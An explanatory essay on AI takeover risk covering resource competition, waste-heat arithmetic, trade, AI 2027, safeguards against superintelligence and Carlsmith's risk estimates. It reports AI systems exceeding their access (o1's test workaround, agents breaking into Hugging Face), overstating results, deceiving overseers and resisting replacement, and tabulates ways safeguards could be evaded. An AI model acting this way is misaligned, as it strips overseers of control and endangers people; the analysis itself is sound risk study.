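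The objection is most convincing when failures are small, frequent and easy to see. If an AI causes short power cuts every month, customers will complain, and operators will get regular practice in taking over. The objection is weaker when the service keeps getting better until a rare crisis, because nobody has much reason to pay for spare power stations or manual drills. A misaligned superintelligent system could take advantage of this by keeping power cheap and reliable for as long as it needed people to leave it in charge.

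## Why would this harm people instead of leaving them alone?

A superintelligent system that needs people to maintain its machines has a reason to keep those people fed and supplied with power, at least until robots can do the maintenance. After that, people's welfare depends on whether the system cares about them and on what else it does with the planet. The main arguments for danger describe several ways its pursuit of resources could hurt people even if it didn't hate anyone.

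### From gathering resources to doing harm

The system might have a use for the resources people need to live. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes "infrastructure profusion", in which a system turns more and more of the world into equipment that serves its goal. In his best-known example, an AI that manages a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips. "The Problem" (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument and lists air, sunlight, water, food and human bodies as matter or energy that a system could put to other uses.

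A superintelligent AI would be more likely to come into conflict with people over land than over the material in their bodies. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than the steel the world makes in three months. Farming takes up over a third of all land, and solar panels also need open, sunny ground. The AI might not need to seize anything. If it were rich enough, it could outbid farmers for land and water, and households for electricity.

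A system could also make the Earth unlivable as a side effect, even if it had no use for anything people have. A factory's waste can kill the fish in a river in the same way. MIRI suggests that if a system built self-replicating machinery fast enough, the waste products and heat could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months.

The system might also harm people because they could get in its way, either by trying to switch it off or by building a second superintelligence with different goals, which MIRI considers a threat to any such system. A system that could easily remove all its rivals would therefore have a reason to do so. This is a good reason to expect it to disarm people, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill them. Building a rival takes advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, so a system could prevent it by controlling those factories.

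Finally, a system might keep people alive but decide how they live. If it controlled electricity, water and payments, it could set conditions on people's access to them. Bostrom warns that even a goal that concerns people can go wrong, and gives the example of a system that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. A system with the more ordinary goal of minimising accidental deaths might achieve it by banning mountaineering and rationing car journeys, and people would be unable to vote it out.

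### How much industry would overheat the planet?

A short calculation can check the argument about heat, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre (NASA, *Climate and Earth’s Energy Budget*), which comes to about 122,000 TW over the whole surface.

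Six doublings would take energy use from 19 TW to 1,216 TW, which is 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. A little over three more would take it to 10%.

Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to estimate how much waste heat would warm a planet:

warming = T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

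Here T is the surface temperature in kelvins, about 288 for Earth, and q is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The warming is 0.7°C when q is 1% and 6.9°C when it is 10%. Using 255 kelvins, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates into space, gives 0.6°C and 6.1°C. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) finds a similar 7°C of warming at about 12,000 TW.

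These figures assume that the heat spreads evenly, that the oceans have had time to warm, and that greenhouse gases, clouds and ice don't change. But warmer air would hold more water vapour and some ice would melt, and both would probably add to the warming. For comparison, Balbi and Lingam put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre.

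The calculation also assumes that the energy comes from nuclear power or fuels, which release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. If pale desert reflects 30% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel adds heat equal to 20% of the sunlight. On dark ground that already absorbs 90%, it adds almost none. But a system that used solar power to avoid overheating the planet would compete with people for land. If panels turn 20% of sunlight into electricity and the ground receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, generating 1,216 TW would take about 30 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Africa.

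How soon the heat would matter depends on how fast energy use grows.

| Growth in total energy use | Waste heat reaches 1% | Waste heat reaches 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% a year, the rate in 2025 | about 250 years | about 380 years |
| 2.1% a year, the average since 1964 | about 195 years | about 300 years |
| 15% a year | about 30 years | about 45 years |
| Doubling every year | 6 years | just over 9 years |
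| Doubling every 10 days | 2 months | 3 months |

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give the average since 1964 in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They also report that AI's electricity demand has recently grown by about 15% a year, and calculate that if all energy use grew that fast, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. People would be unable to live here long before that (DSHR's Blog, 2026). However, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so total energy use is growing much more slowly than AI's share of it.

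MIRI's "few months" would require growth something like that in the last row. No present industry grows nearly that fast. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so even if a solar-powered industry put all its output into making more panels, it would take about eight months to double. Bacteria can double in less than an hour with enough food, and MIRI expects a superintelligent system to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms. Nobody has shown that either could build an industry on this scale.

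The oceans would also delay the warming by years, so reaching 10% in three months would not heat the planet by 7°C in that time. But at that rate of growth, waste heat would be eight times greater after another month.

If energy use doubled every year, the growth would still threaten people within a decade. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber found in 2010 that with about 7°C of warming, some regions would start to have spells of heat and humidity that people could not survive without cooling. With 11–12°C, those regions would include the places where most people now live. People would see this coming, but that would help only if they could still stop the growth.

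### Would trade protect people?

A common reason for optimism is that people might remain useful. The economist Noah Smith has argued that, because of comparative advantage, people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains the idea with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

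A superintelligent system might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but that would use computing time it could spend finding primes, so it might pay people to do the maintenance.

Whether an AI would gain from hiring people depends on which resources are scarce. Suppose a robot can do a repair in an hour, using one kilowatt-hour of electricity and an hour of a chip's time, while a person needs a day. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day just to stay alive. Hiring the person makes sense if chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, but the robot uses less energy, so it is the better choice when energy is scarce. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power for itself and "let humans starve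 in the dark".

Even when people have a comparative advantage, their work may not pay enough to live on, as *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out. Horses are the usual example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Horses could still do some work, but for most of them it no longer covered the cost of their feed.

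The theory also assumes that each side can refuse to trade and be left alone. A commenter on *Comparative Advantage and AI* notes that the theory only compares trading with leaving each other alone, so one side might do even better by killing the other and taking its property. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that almost every problem has a more efficient solution than using humans. If that is right, a superintelligent system would soon find a better use for the resources it was paying people.

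AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that the strong can gain by trading with the weak, even when the two are very unequal. Ants could do jobs worth paying for, such as cleaning narrow pipes, and the main obstacle is that people cannot make a deal with them. People and AI systems could make deals because they can talk to each other. This is a fair point, but it does not show that such trade would last or that the weaker side would keep its land. European colonists traded extensively with Native Americans and still took most of their land.

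### The price of a little sunlight

Another hope is that a superintelligent system could leave Earth alone because it would give up very little by doing so. The solar system is enormous, and Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Even a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap to let sunlight reach Earth.

Yudkowsky answered this argument in 2024, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He calculates that leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy the system collects by about 0.000000045%. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault might spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect him to give it to a stranger. Similarly, a system that did not care about people would have no reason to give up even a tiny part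 of its energy for them.

The reply is sound, but it applies only to a system that doesn't care about people at all. Leaving people alone would require the system to give up so little that even very slight concern for them could be enough to make it do so. The small size of the sacrifice is therefore a reason for optimism only if there are also grounds to expect the system to have some concern for people.

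Sparing people would also take a much larger share of the system's resources at first. A system that had just escaped human control would have all its factories, mines and power stations on Earth, and leaving people their farmland and electricity might mean giving up a large part of what it could use. That share would fall to less than a billionth only after the system had expanded across the solar system, and people would have to survive until then.

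Some people hope instead for an easygoing superintelligence that takes a few gigawatts and then stops. Yudkowsky replies that companies make more money from AI that works hard on difficult problems, so they would replace an easygoing system with a more persistent one. His example of this persistence is OpenAI's o1, which found during a security test in 2024 that the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start. It found another way into the test system, restarted the program and had it print the answer. Even if many systems were easygoing, one ambitious system could be enough to use up the sunlight.

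### Would it learn to care?

Training might give a system some concern for people. Language models learn from human writing, much of which is about how to treat others, and developers then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. As the last argument showed, the concern would not have to be strong.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. MIRI compares training to evolution, which favoured people who ate nutritious food but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a system trained to please people might come to value some sign of their approval, and with enough power it might find a way to produce that sign without them.

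The comparison with evolution is suggestive but not conclusive. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system, read some of its internal activity and train it again. People also evolved real concern for their children, along with the taste for sugar. Present models often refuse to do harm, and at least one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part. But the others carried on, so whatever concern those models had was not reliable.

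The system would also have to care about people's welfare, not just their survival. People care about gorillas enough to maintain reserves for them, yet have cleared much of the gorillas' former forest. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so keeping everyone alive would take only about 800 gigawatts. But people now use about 2,300 watts each, mostly for heating, transport and industry, and a system that cared only about human survival could cut off nearly all the energy beyond what their bodies need.

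### A bargain backed by law

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the incentives so that safety would not depend on the AI being kind. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by only 40%, the owner has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

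Conflict between people and a superintelligent AI can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, they share 6,000. Both do better by holding back than by fighting, but neither can trust the other to hold back.

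If people and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, it would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce the promise. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then make many small exchanges, each worth 3 points to both sides. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

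Attacking would still make sense for a side that expected the other to attack. The bargain is also fragile if trade might end. Salib and Goldstein say that if the sides valued future gains less, they would generally just need more exchanges. But with these payoffs, if each exchange had more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total would never reach 5,000. For a system that traded once a day, that equals about a 20% chance of trade ending each year. A superintelligent system that was building robots to replace its human workers might expect trade to end much sooner.

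Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would do little good once people had nothing worth buying. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, since either could upset the balance of power. Their proposal is therefore most promising for systems that are roughly as capable as people and still need them. It might give people more time, but it would give little protection against a superintelligent system that had already escaped human control and did not need human labour.

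### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable disaster

Harm on this scale need not mean that everyone dies. In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation that often works on national security, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate changes to the climate. RAND could not rule out extinction but found it would be extremely hard to bring about. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone and considered pandemics a bigger threat.

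The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). People are so numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet that even a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone probably wouldn't cause extinction. To cause it, an AI would have to make extinction its goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without humans.

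This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could wipe out humanity in a single attack. It applies less to side effects, because a system that kept expanding its industry could make the planet uninhabitable without aiming to kill anyone. People in remote places who might survive a pandemic could not escape a planet that kept getting hotter.

The study also barely covers lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. To achieve this, a system would have to keep control of essentials such as energy and communications and prevent people from building anything that could challenge it, but it would not have to find every survivor. Bostrom counts lasting disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction, because it could permanently destroy humanity's potential.

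In a recoverable disaster, people suffer great harm but regain control. For example, a system might shut down power across a continent for a month, killing millions of people, before engineers disable the system and rebuild the grid. Later generations could still choose how to live. By contrast, a system could take permanent control without killing anyone, and people might live comfortably for decades before it took their land for another use.

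Lasting disempowerment seems easier to cause than extinction. Overheating the planet would require hundreds of times as much energy as people use today, and an engineered pandemic would have to reach even isolated communities. To gain control over essentials, an AI could start with the power stations and networks that already exist, especially if people had voluntarily handed them over.

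## Could a superintelligent system overcome human resistance?

If an AI system started to take over power stations and networks, people would try to stop it. To prevail, the system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability or resources large enough to overcome all opposition. The opposition could include every government, army and company, along with any AI systems still on their side, so being more capable than any one of them would not be enough.

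The United States came close to such an advantage between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons, but it never tried to use its weapons to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, victory was uncertain, and many Americans would have opposed the attempt. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI system might be less cautious and would not have to keep generals and voters on its side.

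*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat the nuclear weapons too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher. An uncontrolled AI system would need something closer to a strategic monopoly to overcome human resistance, unless it could persuade or deceive the people who command those weapons.

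### Routes to a decisive advantage

Many takeover scenarios begin with research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a superintelligence as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. Such a system could design weapons, chips or software years before anyone else.

A superintelligent system could also run many copies of itself. Copies can start with the same memories, share what each one learns and work without rest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines more and better chips with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would be enough to run about ten billion copies for each one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth, although more capable models may need more compute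 per copy. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool them all.

A system that can persuade people could gain the use of armies and factories it does not own. Before capable chatbots existed, Yudkowsky tested this idea by playing an AI that tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* recounts that the gatekeeper often, but not always, gave in. These were informal games with a few volunteers, so they show that some people can be persuaded, but not how often a general or an engineer would be.

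These gains could build on each other if a system used its research ability to improve itself. Suppose the first doubling of that ability takes a year, and every doubling makes research 1.6 times faster. If each doubling requires 1.2 times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and ability grows a thousandfold in under four years. If each doubling requires twice as much work, it takes a quarter longer, and ability grows only eightfold in the same period. Genewein and colleagues expect even explosive growth to level off eventually, but nobody knows at what point.

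The faster this process is, the larger the advantage a head start gives. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival has about three times as much. If growth sped up to tenfold a month, the same lead would give it a million times as much. This is why Bostrom thought one project would probably gain a decisive advantage if the change took days, but probably not if it took decades.

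### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-known story of such a takeover is "AI 2027", published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to help build the next. China steals the weights of one model, which makes both countries reluctant to slow down. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so they do roughly a year's work every week. Agent-4 does not share its developers' aims, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

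Researchers find signs of this, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "Race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and its successor gives such good advice that officials come to rely on it. The United States and China both let AI systems build robot factories because each fears the other's army. The American and Chinese systems then strike a deal. Once robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "Slowdown" ending, the committee stops using Agent-4, researchers build systems that are easier to understand, and AI is hugely beneficial.

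Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario "speculative science fiction". The scenario is indeed unlikely to happen exactly as written, because it depends on a long series of events. But the "Race" ending is useful because it shows how a system could overcome human resistance without having to win a war against a prepared opponent. People give it most of what it needs, and it attacks only when they can no longer resist.

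The *AI 2027* forecasts have since moved in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90% of the story's, but a change to the group's model made very fast takeoffs less likely.

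The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They use the term to mean roughly that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had earlier given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

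### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The November forecast relies on METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes the results. METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. On that guess, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, enough by itself to make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of "AI 2027".

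METR acknowledges that the 80% is the weakest number in this calculation. If the true speed-up were 1.1, the same share would mean that AI had sped up progress by only 8%. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for that conclusion.

A test by the research group Epoch AI found more limited abilities. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

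Both findings could be right if AI speeds up engineering while people still supply most of the ideas. Suppose engineering is half the work of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if engineering took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast. Speeding it up further would require AI to do the rest of the work as well.

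The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that this would lead to an explosion. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that current systems have not shown that they can choose the right experiments, spot important conceptual problems or invent new architectures, and that progress might level off even if they could. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 weaken the first point. For example, Anthropic reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of an important new algorithm with no human input. However, checking a proof takes little computation, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

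### Dependence on people and machines

A system that had won the research race would still need hardware. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an advanced AI system needs to function on a global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People now run nearly all of these, and plans for stopping such a system target the same five.

A system that disabled humanity too early would soon lose its electricity, though its chips would last longer. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would still be working after six and a half years. But making new chips requires a supply chain that spans many countries, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced ones. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most of these are arms that repeat a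 few movements in one place and cannot drive to a substation to replace a transformer.

This dependence protects people well against a sudden attack, but less well against a system that can wait. People would build the robots and power stations the system lacks if it paid them enough, or if they feared falling behind a rival, as in "AI 2027". The protection also shrinks as companies automate more of this work for ordinary commercial reasons. A good warning sign would be robots that can build and repair chips, power equipment and other robots without human help.

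### Problems that thinking alone solves slowly

Some tasks take time no matter how fast a system thinks. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies and other things that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. If designing a new weapon takes a year of thought and a year of experiments, thinking 100 times faster cuts the total from 24 months to just over 12. To finish much sooner, the system would have to run more experiments at once, simulate them or find a design that needs fewer.

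Chaos also limits planning. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until a forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten doublings, or about 20 days. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argues that an agent cannot control what it cannot predict. Another replies that machines could still influence many outcomes that people now manage badly. The reply is persuasive because control often depends more on quick correction than on long forecasts. A cyclist cannot predict every wobble of the next mile but can correct each one as it happens. A system could similarly adjust to people's responses, as long as it could keep watching them.

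Many of the more extreme scenarios involve feats that may be physically impossible. Astral Codex Ten (2025) gives the usual reply, that a chimpanzee up a tree might feel safe from people because it cannot imagine ladders or helicopters. This is a good reason not to assume we can list every possible attack. But people needed centuries of experiments and a great deal of industry to get from ladders to helicopters. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* objects that people who fear these scenarios imagine a superintelligence as the hero of a television series, who can find some advantage in any situation. We can rarely tell from the known physical limits whether a particular feat, such as building nanorobots that can reshape matter at will, is possible, so physics cannot settle most of this dispute.

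### "AI as Normal Technology"

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that intelligence turns directly into power. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption tends to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust AI with important tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones.

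Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would help much with every task. A better chess player can keep finding better moves, but election results depend partly on chance and on facts nobody has. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting such events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their account of adoption is convincing for hospitals and banks, but less relevant to a system that acts without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, took access that nobody had given them. A superintelligent system could also start new companies, which would have no old buildings or habits to change. And although slow adoption gives people time, they may not use it well.

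Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasise that defenders will have AI. If an uncontrolled system had 1% of the world's compute and people ran equally capable, loyal systems on the rest, the uncontrolled system would be badly outmatched. Rival states might intervene earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give its owner a strategic monopoly, if they notice it in time.

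Other AI systems are less help against a superintelligent system if they are months behind it during a period of rapid growth, or if they share its flaw. None of the agents on OpenAI's message board is known to have alerted a human. Defenders would be safer with systems from several developers, trained in different ways, than with many copies of one model.

### Safeguards that rest on physics and mathematics

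Researchers at RAND have looked for defences that would work even against a much more intelligent opponent. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon began this work in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which proposes a framework for identifying fundamental limits on AI. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater turn such limits into safeguards. They imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield the equipment from radio signals and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

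Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. If AIvan intercepts the letters "XQ", no amount of intelligence can reveal whether the message was "GO" or "NO", because some key turns each of those into "XQ".

AIvan could still try to persuade someone to reveal the key, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve any access. If a system had a 20% chance of persuading each of five guards, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If it tried 1,000 such sites, however, it would have a 27% chance of getting into at least one. A single fake emergency might also fool all five guards. But each failed attempt gives someone a chance to raise the alarm.

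*Hardening against AI takeover* replies that people have already defeated many of these safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, reached a plant whose control network had no internet connection. The paper also questions whether anyone could protect all the world's weapons, water supplies and power stations in time if AI improved quickly. But Vermeer and Heitzenrater aim to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, rather than to guarantee perfect security. One successful attack does not show that a safeguard fails to meet that aim.

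The mathematical limits looked firmer before October 2026. Most encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that no quick method exists. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle about whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of choices. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October with a machine-checked proof, and researchers soon found simpler ones, as Lance Fortnow describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Many results showing that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support.

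The refutation does not make every such puzzle easy. Trying every combination of 1,000 yes-or-no choices takes up to 2^1000 steps. A method that needed only 2^100 would be far faster, but a supercomputer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. *10 quick takes about AGI* had already argued that complexity theory puts no practical bound on AI, because its results mainly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem, however large. An attacker has to break only one key. For the same reason, refuting a general hypothesis does not by itself make any particular key breakable.

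The results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, matter more directly because the new US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic published a much faster quantum method, found by an internal Claude model, for solving some of these problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography" (November 2026) that the method does not break either standard, but the panel expects the attack to improve. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat" (December 2026) reports that separate, unpublished discoveries about older encryption led US officials to urge a faster switch to the new standards.

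| Safeguard | What it relies on | After the results of late 2026 | How a system might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | A problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly | Still secure, with less certainty about the future | Find a better method, or steal the key |
| One-time pad | Information theory | Unchanged | Steal the pad |
| No network connection | Physics | Unchanged | Get someone to carry in a device |
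| Approval by several people | Human judgement | Unchanged | Deceive or bribe all of them |

Safeguards that depend on an unproved mathematical assumption are the most likely to fail as AI improves. But a system may never need to break them. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using passwords and keys that people had left exposed.

### Small armies that took large empires

Small groups have sometimes overcome much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

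The Spaniards had help in conquering the Aztec and Inca empires. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. Pizarro reached the Inca Empire just after a civil war. The British East India Company later conquered much of India with an army made up mostly of Indians. An AI system could likewise exploit divisions between countries, and might find many people who hoped to use it against their rivals.

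Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led roughly 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Even Cortés lost hundreds of men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520. He recovered because he had allies nearby and could get reinforcements by sea. A failed attempt by an AI system would alert people, but surviving copies might learn from it.

These cases may understate the danger, because the conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. But they also overstate it, because Cortés could get ships, weapons and recruits from outside Mexico, while an uncontrolled system would depend on the people it was trying to overcome until robots could run its power stations and make its chips.

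## How likely do experts think this is?

Published estimates of the chance that AI permanently ends human control range from below 0.01% to above 99%, partly because people are answering different questions. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

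### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Such a system need not be superintelligent, because it could still be worse than people at many other things.

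Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all six have a deadline of 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
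5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

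His probability for the third premise is fairly low partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many power-seeking systems, unless they managed to hide their behavior. For the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is a long way from the end of human power. But he thought a world that had let so much damage happen would already be in serious trouble.

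The answer depends heavily on a few of these numbers.

| Change to Carlsmith's 2021 figures | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 and 2 rise to 95% | 8.9% |
| Premise 3 rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premises 1 and 2 rise to 95%, and premise 3 to 80% | 17.8% |
| Premise 5 falls to 5% | 0.6% |

AI progress in 2025 and 2026 is most relevant to the first two premises. Carlsmith's 65% estimate for the first now looks too low, since AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and agents can break into simulated company networks without help. The second looks close to certain, because the leading companies already compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

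Evidence on the third premise is mixed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after training that had rewarded some of the same methods, but the same models behaved far better in the set-up OpenAI uses for its products. On the fourth premise, no incident so far has caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith doubted this premise partly because he expected smaller incidents to come first and people to learn from them. Smaller incidents have now happened, and the response has been uneven. OpenAI paused training twice, but only after its staff had failed to act on earlier warning signs. No incident has directly tested the fifth premise, and the sixth is largely a question of ethics.

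### Does multiplying give the right answer?

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a risk look too small. Carlsmith points out that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% cannot reach an overall probability above 53% with six premises, or 35% with ten, however strong the evidence is. People may also judge later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards would have failed, which should make further failures seem more likely.

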